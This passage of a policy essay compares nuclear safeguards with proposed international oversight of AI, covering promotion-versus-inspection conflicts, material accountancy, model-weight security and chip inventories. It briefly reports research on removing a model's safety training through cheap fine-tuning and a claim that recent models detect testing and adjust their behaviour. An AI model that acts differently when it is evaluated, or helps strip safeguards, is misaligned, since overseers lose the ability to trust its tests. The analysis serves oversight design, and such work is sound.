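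Sokolski also argues that once a government has spent billions on reactors, its utilities, contractors and officials want the spending to continue, and that countries selling reactors compete for customers. Sokolski (2014), in *Moving Beyond Pretense*, had already complained that officials and industry play down the danger of civil nuclear material ending up in bombs.

Most of this evidence is about governments, but the argument also applies to the IAEA. Its Director General has to want both more nuclear power and strict inspection, and may hesitate to embarrass a country that is about to build its first reactor. This worry seems reasonable but is hard to prove, because an inspectorate that holds back rarely leaves a record of it.

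In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply Sokolski's lesson about reactors to AI. They argue that multilateral frameworks for technology with both civil and military uses "diffuse" it to countries determined to make weapons. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument. A better-designed agency would not satisfy them, because they reject any AI arms control with China and want the United States to act alone in denying its rivals the technology.

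### India, Syria and Saudi Arabia

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from Cirus, a research reactor that Canada had supplied on generous terms. The US Atomic Energy Commission had sold India ten tons of heavy water for the reactor. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. India had promised both suppliers that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful.

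India made these promises to other governments before the IAEA existed, and Cirus was not under IAEA safeguards. The case is therefore good evidence that promotion can spread the means to make a bomb, but it provides no evidence about whether an international inspectorate would be lenient with a country it also assists.

The suppliers were lenient with India. In September 1955 Isidor Rabi, who chaired the commission's advisory committee, warned the State Department that without effective international controls even India would go into "the weapons business" once it had some plutonium. The Arms Control Association's history concludes that Washington did not strictly enforce its own export rules and was eager to please India for Cold War reasons. It also reports $93 million in American loans and grants to India between 1954 and 1974. Three-quarters went to a power station at Tarapur, which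 was under IAEA safeguards and did not provide the plutonium for the explosion. This suggests the conditions on the help mattered more than the amount.

The IAEA's jobs of promoting and policing nuclear technology conflicted in Syria. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the United States later said had been a reactor for producing plutonium. The IAEA was still investigating in November 2008 when its Board of Governors considered a study of where Syria might build a nuclear power station, at a cost of about $350,000. The United States, Canada and Australia objected. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, replied that the agency could not deny help to a member because of unproven accusations, and the Board let the study go ahead. In 2011, the Board found that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement by building an undeclared reactor.

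A siting study does not explain how to make plutonium, so the damage was mainly to the agency's credibility. Splitting the agency would not have settled the dispute, because a separate aid body would have received the same request and known less about the investigation. The IAEA needed a clear rule on whether aid continues while a country is under investigation.

The planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia is a current example. President Trump announced it in July 2026 and sent it to Congress in August. It could allow uranium enrichment up to 20 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Most power reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and machines that can enrich it to 20 percent can also reach the roughly 90 percent that bomb designers prefer. Any enrichment in the kingdom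 would depend on a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol. A bilateral arrangement would strengthen IAEA monitoring, but only at sites where the two countries work together. In an issue brief of 30 November 2026, the Arms Control Association objects that inspectors could not visit a centrifuge workshop that held no nuclear material, even though centrifuges enrich uranium. It adds that the United States has never given enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

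Specialists disagree about the US-Saudi nuclear deal. Squassoni (2026), in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn’t dead*, sees a risk that it will overturn 50 years of nonproliferation policy, while Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, views it more favourably. On 1 December 2026, two senators expected a vote within days on their resolution to block the deal, but Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, thought the resolution was unlikely to pass Congress.

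The US government is promoting the deal in the hope of business for American companies, and the IAEA is not selling anything. Still, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi called the inspection terms "very satisfactory" in November. A critic would say he was welcoming a new customer that had refused the Additional Protocol, his best inspection tool. But Saudi Arabia had not accepted the protocol anyway, and he may have been satisfied because some extra access at the joint sites is better for inspectors than none. Both explanations fit what he said, and outsiders would have less reason to wonder which was right if the IAEA had no promotional job.

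### What the benefits bought

Defenders reply that states accepted inspection because they got nuclear help in return. Most states had no bomb programme and little to gain from having foreigners check their laboratories. The 1956 negotiations support this, since they stalled when Washington asked recipients to give up their used fuel.

The Arms Control Association's history accepts that Israel, India and Pakistan diverted American help to military ends. It also credits Atoms for Peace with creating the IAEA, the idea of safeguards and the expectation that states will not acquire the bomb. It names Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea as places where these controls detected and stopped military use of civil technology. Sokolski lists the same four as countries that a civil programme brought close to the bomb, and both accounts may be right.

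No one can know how many states would have accepted inspectors without the benefits. Many had another reason to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since their neighbours would have to give up the bomb as well. It seems safe to say that the benefits helped, but it is less clear that the system would have failed without them.

Defenders also argue that the IAEA already keeps the two jobs apart. The Department of Safeguards has its own staff and deputy director general, and its inspectors' salaries do not depend on reactor sales. In the mid-2020s the agency's regular budget was about €400 million a year, of which verification took around €160 million, more than any other programme. Most of the money for projects in member states came from a separate fund of voluntary contributions, which had a yearly target of a little over €90 million.

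The separation between promotion and inspection ends at the top, where both answer to the same Director General and Board. Governments also negotiate the two budgets together. Developing countries have often resisted extra money for safeguards unless spending on technical help rises too, so the demand for promotional work can limit spending on inspection.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once gave one domestic agency both jobs, but later abandoned the arrangement. A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for encouraging a private nuclear power industry and licensing its reactors. That September, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". The prediction was awkward because he also headed the industry's safety regulator.

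By the early 1970s, critics complained that the commission treated safety and environmental questions as obstacles to the industry's growth. In 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had not properly applied a new environmental law when licensing reactors. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. In January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a separate energy research agency took over research, promotion and weapons work. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

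The Atomic Energy Commission is a stronger warning for an AI agency than for the IAEA. The commission could approve a doubtful reactor to please the industry. The IAEA grants no licences, and its inspectors have limited discretion when they measure plutonium. An AI agency that judged whether a model was safe enough to release would have a great deal of discretion, because experts disagree about which tests a model should have to pass.

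### What could an AI agency offer?

In 1953, few countries could build a reactor or enrich uranium, so an offer of help was valuable. A trained AI model is harder to use as a reward. An article in Lawfare points out that one person's use of a model takes nothing away from anyone else's, and that a model can be copied for free. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were offering it to customers within weeks, according to Dodge and Hochberg. A government that can download a good model has no reason to admit inspectors to get one.

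A country might accept a good deal of inspection in exchange for access to a model that developers hold back. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser, and it gave access to a selected group of defenders. But the ability to find such flaws makes the model dangerous as well as valuable to countries outside that group, so an agency that handed out access would be spreading the capability it was supposed to contain.

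That leaves computing power, which is expensive and hard to copy. The US government has already tried to use it as a bargaining tool. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) describe the AI diffusion rule, an export regulation from President Biden's last days in office, as an attempt to balance controlling advanced technology, promoting American products, and gaining leverage for deals with other countries. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, arguing that it would have stifled innovation. When the two goals conflicted within a single government, it chose promotion over control.

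Access to American AI seems to attract countries. In January 2026, Israel and Qatar joined the same US-led framework within 48 hours of each other. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) presents this as something decades of diplomacy had not achieved. But Washington made that offer. An international agency has no chips, and would have to get them from the governments and companies it was meant to inspect. This may be a worse conflict of interest than the IAEA's. A company that donated half of the agency's computing power would not need to ask for lenient inspectors, because the agency would already know it could lose that computing power.

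The possible benefits also differ in how easily the agency could take them back.

| Benefit | Can the agency stop it later? | What a recipient that breaks the rules could do |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at once | Misuse it until someone notices |
| A copy of the model weights | No | Alter the model and remove its safeguards |
| Chips delivered to the country | Only future deliveries | Run any model it has, or train new ones if it has enough chips |
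| Time on chips in a data centre elsewhere | Yes, at once | Misuse it if the operator does not check |
| Training for engineers and regulators | Only future courses | Keep the skills |

Nuclear help falls between these rows. A reactor needs fresh fuel, so a supplier keeps some influence while the country cannot make its own. Chips work for years with only electricity and occasional repairs.

### Chips for Peace

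*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts the nuclear bargain to AI. Members would make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little, and to keep non-members from undercutting the arrangement, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The benefits would compensate countries for accepting the rules. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. *Sharing the AI Windfall* builds on this plan and also treats shared benefits as a reason for states to join a coalition on safe AI.

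O'Keefe's list of benefits includes subsidised use of finished models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training and cash. Most of these let a country use AI without giving it the ability to build a frontier model. O'Keefe also warns that under a careless design, a state could leave the agreement and "still walk away with shared assets", such as computing power and model weights. India similarly kept the Cirus reactor, which Canada had supplied, after its nuclear explosion.

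How far shared chips would spread the dangerous capability depends on how many are shared. A thousand H100s, the Nvidia chips that leading developers were buying in 2023, can together do about 4 × 10^17 useful operations per second. They would need nearly eight years to reach Belfield's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, while a hundred thousand would need about a month. Newer chips are several times faster, but a regional pool of a thousand would still be a very slow way to train a frontier model. It could, however, run a model that someone else had trained and that was then published or stolen. An agency that shares chips would therefore have to consider what runs on them as well as how many it hands over.

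Renting out computing time avoids much of this. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* recommends renting out chips in American data centres as a safer way to give other countries access. An agency could run such a centre itself. This would resemble the State Department's idea of an IAEA that operated the sensitive fuel plants and supplied only their product.

Recipients may not like renting, because a country that rents can lose its access overnight, perhaps over a quarrel unrelated to AI. O'Keefe acknowledges that China may offer technology with fewer conditions, and that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's help has fallen short of its promises. The features that make a benefit safe to give also make it less attractive, and no proposal can avoid this completely. O'Keefe sensibly suggests that recipient countries should help design the benefits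 from the start, but they may well ask for chips of their own.

### One agency or two

The best reason to have one agency both promote and police is that it can use its aid as leverage. In March 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the IAEA's Board froze or curbed 22 of the 55 aid projects involving the country. It could do so in one meeting because it controlled the aid. A single agency can also offer something to governments that would otherwise face only inspections and demands, and its technical staff can work on both promotion and policing.

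If separate agencies handled promotion and inspection, the chief inspector could report a violation without putting promotional programmes at risk. Governments could fund inspection without having to match that money with aid, and companies could donate computing power to the promotional agency, which would not judge whether their models are safe.

Much of the argument for having one agency both promote and police supports only putting both functions in one treaty. Articles III and IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty link inspection to nuclear help, but they do not require the same organisation to provide both, and much of the help has always come directly from other governments. An AI treaty could let one body supply computing time only to countries that hold a certificate from another. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement includes such a certificate, though the agency issuing it would also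 help to spread AI's benefits. Chips for Peace could work with either structure, because its richer members would be obliged to share the benefits, while its central organisation would mainly set standards and check compliance.

If promotion and policing are separated, the body that supplies the benefits may ignore the inspectors, especially if it measures its success by how many countries it helps. The treaty would have to make supply stop automatically when a country loses its certificate. It would also need a rule for the months or years when inspectors suspect a violation but cannot yet prove it. The IAEA had no such rule in the Syrian case. For example, supply might continue at its existing level, with no new projects.

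Separate agencies for promoting and policing AI seem better if inspectors will judge whether models are safe. If inspectors will only check declared chips or training runs against a fixed limit, one agency with separate departments is probably enough, as long as it does not depend on the companies it inspects for the benefits it distributes. In both cases, a proposal that promises benefits should specify who can stop them after inspectors report a violation, and what the country would still have once they stop.

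## Deciding what to count: how material accountancy works and why software escapes it

An inspectorate that checks declared work against a fixed limit has to count something. The IAEA counts nuclear material, and it measures plutonium in grams. Von Knebel points out that the agency organises its safeguards around material instead of activities or safety procedures, and that a material is covered because it could help make a bomb, however radioactive it is. The agency uses material accountancy, which records how much nuclear material enters, leaves and remains in a defined area, then checks the records against what is there. Critics of an IAEA for AI doubt that a similar method can work for software. They are mostly right, but accountancy is also much weaker for plutonium than people on either side tend to assume.

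### From the operator's books to the closed balance

The cycle starts before a plant receives any material, when the state sends the IAEA a description of the plant's layout and of how material will move through it, according to the agency's safeguards glossary. The agency then divides the plant into material balance areas. An area can be any size, as long as the operator can measure everything inside it and everything that crosses its boundary. A state can ask for a special area around a step that involves trade secrets, so that inspectors can concentrate on what goes in and out. AI developers would probably want the same for their training methods.

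Once the plant is running, the operator measures each batch of material that arrives or leaves and enters the result in a ledger. The operator also records changes inside the area. For instance, a reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and half of any stock of plutonium-241 decays in a little over 14 years. The running total is the book inventory, the amount that should be present. The state reports these figures to the IAEA.

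About once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, cleaning out the equipment as far as possible and measuring everything in the area. IAEA inspectors come at the same time or shortly afterwards. They compare the operator's list with the ledger, count containers, and pick some for closer checks. They may weigh a container, or measure the neutrons and gamma rays it gives off, which indicates what is inside without opening it. They also take small samples for chemical analysis at the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria. These measurements let the agency check the operator's records without relying on the operator's own instruments.

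Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material in the months between inspectors' visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not keep anyone out. Some seals are simple numbered devices for a single use. Others have a loop, often of optical fibre, and a battery-powered circuit that records every opening. If the seal is intact and the cameras have recorded nothing suspicious, inspectors have less need to measure the container again.

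The operator then closes the balance by comparing the books with the physical inventory:

> MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. Receipts here include any plutonium produced in the area, and shipments include recorded losses such as decay and measured waste. A plant that opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and finds 530 kg at the end has a MUF of 20 kg.

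Whether 20 kg is alarming depends on the kind of plant. At an ordinary power reactor, the material sits in fuel assemblies that inspectors can count, and MUF should be zero. A plant that handles its material as liquid, gas or powder nearly always has some MUF, because no measurement is perfect and material sticks inside pipes and filters. The figure can be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. Only a few sites have this problem. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, counted about 25 plants worldwide that were enriching uranium, separating plutonium from used fuel, or making new fuel from that plutonium.

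### How much matters, and how soon

Under the 1972 model agreement, the inspectors' objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", which *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* treats as the technical definition of the purpose of safeguards. Diversion means moving declared material to a forbidden use. The IAEA has defined both "significant" and "timely" numerically.

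A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It allows for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The deadlines reflect how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if its workshops were ready and it had already practised with a substitute. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the detection goals in the last column.

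| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for separated plutonium | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
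| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The agency can allow itself more time when a state has accepted the Additional Protocol and the agency has found no sign of undeclared activity there.

### What the measurements can detect

Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an uncertainty of 1%, the figure the IAEA's glossary gives for plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. The standard deviation of the plant's yearly material unaccounted for (MUF) is then 80 kg. Even if nobody takes anything, MUF will be more than 80 kg above or below zero in roughly one year out of three.

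Inspectors must choose the value of MUF that triggers an alarm. To limit false alarms to 5%, they set it at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A state that removes exactly 132 kg then has an even chance of escaping detection, because measurement error is as likely to reduce the apparent loss as to increase it. For the alarm to sound 95% of the time, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, for a total of about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

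If a state took 8 kg, enough for one bomb, the alarm would sound about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were taken.

Specialists have known this since at least 1990, when Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the argument. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, re-examined it 15 years later. For Rokkasho, a very large Japanese plutonium separation plant, Miller estimated the smallest detectable loss at 246 kg, which corresponds to a throughput of about 7,500 kg a year. An outside advisory group had recommended that the IAEA aim for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with a false alarm rate below 5%. Kuperman and colleagues report that the agency acknowledged it could not meet this standard for one significant quantity and adopted a goal based on what its instruments could achieve. By 1991 it had apparently dropped that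 goal too.

These critics are also advocates. Lyman thinks such plants should not operate unless inspectors can reliably catch diversion, and both papers have links to Sokolski's Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. Others disagreed at the time, and J. E. Lovett titled a paper for a 1990 American Physical Society symposium "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective". But the calculation depends only on the throughput and the size of the error, not on anyone's view of nuclear power.

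Instruments would have to improve enormously for the plant to detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, since it would need an uncertainty of about 0.03%. Lyman argues that there has been little progress, citing the IAEA's expected uncertainty, which was 1% in Miller's paper and still 1% in 2001. It is also 1% in the current glossary. The unchanged figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agency set these values in the 1970s, according to the glossary. The agency keeps a separate list of targets for individual measurements, which it updates as instruments improve.

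The other remedy is to close the balance more often. In one week the plant handles about 154 kg, so the standard deviation falls to about 1.5 kg and the detectable loss to about 5 kg, leaving aside errors in measuring what is still inside the equipment. Miller likewise found that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly inventories would leave no time to run the plant. Near-real-time accountancy is meant to avoid this problem by measuring or estimating what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant runs, but that brings back some of the error. A state could also take 150 grams a week over a long period. Adding up the results from many weeks would help to expose this if the errors were random, but not if a scale always read slightly high.

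### Discrepancies at real plants

Lyman gives several examples of large discrepancies that lasted for years. A fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, which opened in 1988, had a MUF of about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994, enough for more than eight bombs. Much of it seemed to be powder stuck inside the sealed boxes where staff handled plutonium. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. Cleaning and new equipment, which cost about $100 million, finally brought the MUF below 10 kg in November 1996.

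A pipe at Thorp, a British plant that separated plutonium, leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant, and nobody noticed for about eight months. The first warning came from the material accounts in March 2005, while several of the plant's safety indicators were malfunctioning. Accountancy worked better than the safety system, but it was still too late, because the European inspectorate responsible for Thorp was supposed to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium within a month.

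No one has shown that a state took plutonium for weapons in either the Japanese or the British case. If inspectors announce a possible diversion whenever the books do not balance, they will usually be accusing an innocent operator of theft, but if they wait until they are sure, they will miss the deadline. Kuperman and colleagues add that operators who get too many false alarms have been known to ignore them or switch the detectors off.

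### What the IAEA adds to the count

The agency therefore supplements accountancy with other measures. Besides seals and cameras, it uses unattended detectors, checks that a plant's design matches what the state declared, and in some states makes random inspections at short notice. It can also test dust for traces of undeclared work. At some plants that separate plutonium, seals on tanks and cameras over the fuel pools help show whether anyone has removed material. But these plants have too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover them all, and Kuperman and colleagues regard such devices as no substitute for better measurement.

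In a document on how it plans inspections for each state, the IAEA (2014) wrote that its work would still centre on the material accounts and on inspectors' checks of them at the plants. Kuperman and colleagues worry that this is less true in practice. In states where the agency has found no undeclared activity, it may check some declared plants less thoroughly because it assumes it would discover any secret workshop where diverted material would have to go next.

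The designers of the Rokkasho system said the most important reason for its success was "the open and full cooperation between all parties". Lyman fairly objects that inspectors most need the system to work when the state is not cooperating.

### Testing model weights against the four conditions

Despite these problems, plutonium suits accountancy well in four respects. It is conserved, so removing any from a site leaves a shortfall there. Inspectors can measure it. A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Finally, plutonium changes slowly enough for a yearly inventory to be useful. Model weights meet most of these conditions poorly.

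Copies of a model are not conserved the way nuclear material is. Suppose a developer starts the year with 12 copies of a model, makes 30 more for its data centres, deletes 8, and finds 34 at the end. The balance is 12 + 30 − 8 − 34 = 0. If an engineer then copies the file to a portable drive and takes it home, inspectors still find 34 copies and the balance is still zero, because the unrecorded copy was both made and removed. Someone stealing a fuel assembly would have to leave a dummy in its place to fool a count, which is unnecessary with a model because the original can stay where it was.

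Model weights are in one sense far easier to measure than plutonium. A computer can confirm exactly which file it has by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if even one of the numbers in the file does. This check has no 1% error, and no material is left behind in pipes. But an inspector who knows the mass of a plutonium sample also knows roughly how much of a bomb it would make, and neither a hash nor a file size reveals how dangerous a model is. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to the weights and training records does not settle how a model will behave, since recent models can detect that someone is testing them and adjust. Rost asserts this more than demonstrates it, but if it is right, an AI agency could not define a significant quantity by inspecting a file. It would need some other measure, such as the amount of computation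 used in training.

Afina and Lewis stress that no one can make a nuclear weapon without special materials, so controlling the materials prevents the weapon. Running a particular AI model likewise requires its weights, but a second developer can train a model with similar abilities without those weights, sometimes by using the first model's answers as training data, a technique called distillation. Weights also have many harmless uses, which makes diversion hard to define. A state that diverts plutonium usually has to move it, whereas a company or government can switch a model from customer service to finding security flaws while the file stays on the same machine.

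The last condition is that the thing being counted changes slowly, but model weights can change quickly. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training on new examples, turns one model into another with a different hash. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes were enough. The IAEA bases its deadlines for detecting diversion on how long a state needs to turn diverted material into bomb parts. By the same reasoning, an AI agency might have minutes to notice that a model had been stolen before the thief removed its safeguards.

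Some of Qi's tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that users could fine-tune only through OpenAI's own service. Gomes rightly concludes that keeping weights secret does not remove the danger. But a company that runs the fine-tuning itself can record each job and refuse some. The company cannot see what happens to a copy on someone else's machine.

Open release makes these problems permanent. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody knows how many copies exist, so there is no opening inventory. Deleting the original does not remove the copies. By 2025, according to Gomes, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and users were increasingly publishing their own altered versions. Smaller models, and compressed versions of larger ones, can run on an ordinary computer, where data-centre monitoring cannot detect them.

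### How far the argument from intangibility goes

Afina and Lewis conclude that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI. Nuclear materials leave measurable traces, they write, while AI is intangible and would be "difficult, if not impossible, to contain", especially as open-source models spread. Stewart also emphasises AI's intangibility and considers it difficult to safeguard in the way that inspectors safeguard nuclear material, according to *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Digital Watch's short summary of his article.

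This seems right for published models, but it doesn't follow as readily for a model that its developer keeps private. The model file may be easy to copy, but it has to be stored on a physical machine in a building with doors and network cables, and Afina and Lewis accept that training can require supercomputers and heavy investment. They also write as if nuclear safeguards consisted only of measuring material. At the largest plutonium plants, where measurement might miss 30 bombs' worth, much of the assurance has to come from seals, cameras and on-site inspectors. Some of these measures could also be used to monitor a model file.

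### Securing and logging the weights

The best reply to the intangibility objection is to give up nuclear accountancy's material balance but keep an equivalent of its seals. Gomes describes several ways to do this with chips that have suitable security features. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can work with encrypted weights without revealing them to the machine's owner. With attestation, the chip produces a signed record of what it has run, which an outsider can check. A provenance registry would list models and where they came from. Gomes would have an international body oversee all this, in a role analogous but not identical to the IAEA's.

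Gomes wants these measures so that developers can keep publishing weights safely. Owners of older chips could still run published models without any of the new protections, which Gomes counts among the problems of the transition. An agency would have an easier job if it began with unpublished frontier models, since only the developer, its cloud providers and perhaps a few customers should have the weights.

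The approach has some precedent at the IAEA, whose electronic seals use cryptography to protect their records of when someone opened them. The agency also uses radiation detectors to detect nuclear material passing through doors and other openings. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If a data centre's only outgoing line carried 10 megabits per second, sending the whole file would take more than 18 days. Inspectors could monitor such a line, and the text of the model's answers would use little of its capacity. Guards would still have to search people for portable drives.

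Broken seals pose a bigger difficulty. According to the IAEA's glossary, a broken seal does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and inspectors ultimately settle the matter by measuring what is there. If all the plutonium is still in the container, they put on a new seal and carry on. Inspectors could not settle the matter this way for model weights. If a power failure left a six-hour gap in a log, they could confirm that the file was still in place and unchanged, but they could not tell from the file whether someone had copied it during those hours. Seals and cameras back up the count in nuclear inspection. For model weights, inspectors would have no such count to fall back on, so the seals and cameras would have to be far more reliable.

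An agency would also have to make sure that developers didn't falsify their logs. Most computer security protects a company's files from outsiders and disloyal employees, but safeguards have to work even when the company, or the government that regulates it, is cheating. The agency would therefore need its own seals on the equipment and the right to examine the chips that produce the records, which developers would resist to protect their trade secrets. When IAEA inspectors came to Brazil's Resende enrichment plant in 2004, they found large parts of it behind walls and coverings for the same reason. Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement on a visit later that year. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at the plant, whatever Brazil hid, but if an AI developer covered its machines, they might have nothing to check.

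The table compares what a count of files would show with the other evidence that might be available.

| What happens | Effect on a count of declared copies | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a copy | None | Records of access, or of data leaving the building |
| The developer publishes the weights | None | The publication, too late to reverse it |
| Someone fine-tunes a declared copy | A file with a new hash, if the altered copy stays on site | Records of what ran on the chips |
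| Someone misuses a declared copy in place | None | Records of how people use the model |
| The developer trains a model in secret | None | Evidence about chips and electricity |

Drafters who want to apply the word "safeguards" to model weights should be able to explain how an inspector's findings on the day after a theft would differ from those of the day before. A register of files would show no difference. Seals and logs might show one, but the drafters would have to decide in advance how the agency would respond to a gap in the records, because recounting the files could not fill it. They should also list the models the system excludes because anyone can already download them.

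## Counting chips instead: the case for compute and the problem of dispersal

Defenders of an IAEA for AI usually answer the software objection by saying that an agency that cannot count copies of a model could count the chips that train and run it. This removes much of the difficulty. A chip cannot be in two places at once, so if someone takes a thousand out of a data centre, the next inventory will be a thousand short. Inspectors should therefore be able to account for chips exactly, as they do for fuel assemblies at a power reactor.

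Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three usual reasons for regulating compute instead of data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and the number of operations in a run roughly indicates what the resulting model can do.

The industry is also concentrated at nearly every step. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made advanced logic chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominated production of the most advanced kind. *AI Chip Sales*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, attributes the large majority of global AI computing power to five chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of that computing power at the end of 2025. The group has no right to enter anyone's premises, but it has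 used satellite images and building permits to compile *AI data centers*, which covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world total.

### Baker's chip inventory

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes in detail how an inventory of chips could work. It covers only training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.

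In Baker's scheme, every advanced AI chip leaves the factory with a unique identifier. States tell an international body where the chips are and which machines make them. They may keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, stores and recycling plants, or in transit between these. Inspectors monitor the gates of chip factories for unrecorded shipments and compare purchases of manufacturing materials with declared output. At a data centre, they pick identifiers at random from the register, and the operator has to produce those chips. They also count the chips in the server rooms to find any that are not on the register, and watch operators destroy old chips.

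Most of these steps have close counterparts in nuclear practice. Baker argues that, after some preparation, the obstacles that troubled nuclear negotiators would be no worse for AI than the ones that states have already accepted. On secrecy, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which is more sensitive than the address of a data centre. Later, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile under a soft cover that hid their design. On cost, Baker estimates that interruptions from IAEA inspections cost about 0.002% of gross world product, and that chip inspections would cost about 0.006% even under very unfavourable assumptions. On precedent, all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones.

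The preparations are substantial. Someone has to develop an affordable way to check what a chip has been doing without exposing the owner's code and data. States also have to set up a first, incomplete inspection system whose legal terms allow it to expand. Baker calls the outlook "qualified optimism", which is fair as long as readers remember that it depends on this work.

### What the hardware can do in 2026

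Counting chips shows only where they are, and an owner can use a chip in a forbidden training run without moving it. Baker therefore also wants each chip to keep a record of its activity that the owner cannot alter without leaving traces.

Ansari reviewed 20 proposed controls of this sort and rated how close each is to use. The table lists the main ones relevant to a register.

| Readiness | Control | What the agency would learn |
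|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, electricity meters | How many chips a site has, who rents them, roughly how hard they are working |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Chip register, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by signal timing | Where each chip is and who controls it |
| Needs research | Meters on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | How much computation a run used, and whether the developer described it truthfully |
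| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only when several governments have approved it | Nothing new, but it could stop a run |

The location checks are cheap. A server at a known address sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set up and run such a network for several years.

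A treaty most needs the controls that would reveal what a chip computed, but these are the furthest from use. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. If work started now, enough chips would have them between 2032 and 2034. Ansari expects the leverage that comes from concentrated chip manufacturing to last until between 2032 and 2036. These dates leave little time to spare, though they are one researcher's reading of the published literature and could easily be off by a few years.

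Ansari accepts that some chips could be tampered with, as long as the agency could find evidence of it afterwards, as with a broken IAEA seal. A state with a good laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but altering thousands one at a time would be impractical. A hidden flaw someone introduced at the factory would be more serious, because every chip in the production run would have it.

So one of Baker's two preparations is still not done three years later. The register could begin much sooner and would be useful, but for now inspectors and companies' own records would be the only sources of information about what the chips were doing.

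### Horowitz and Kahn's objections

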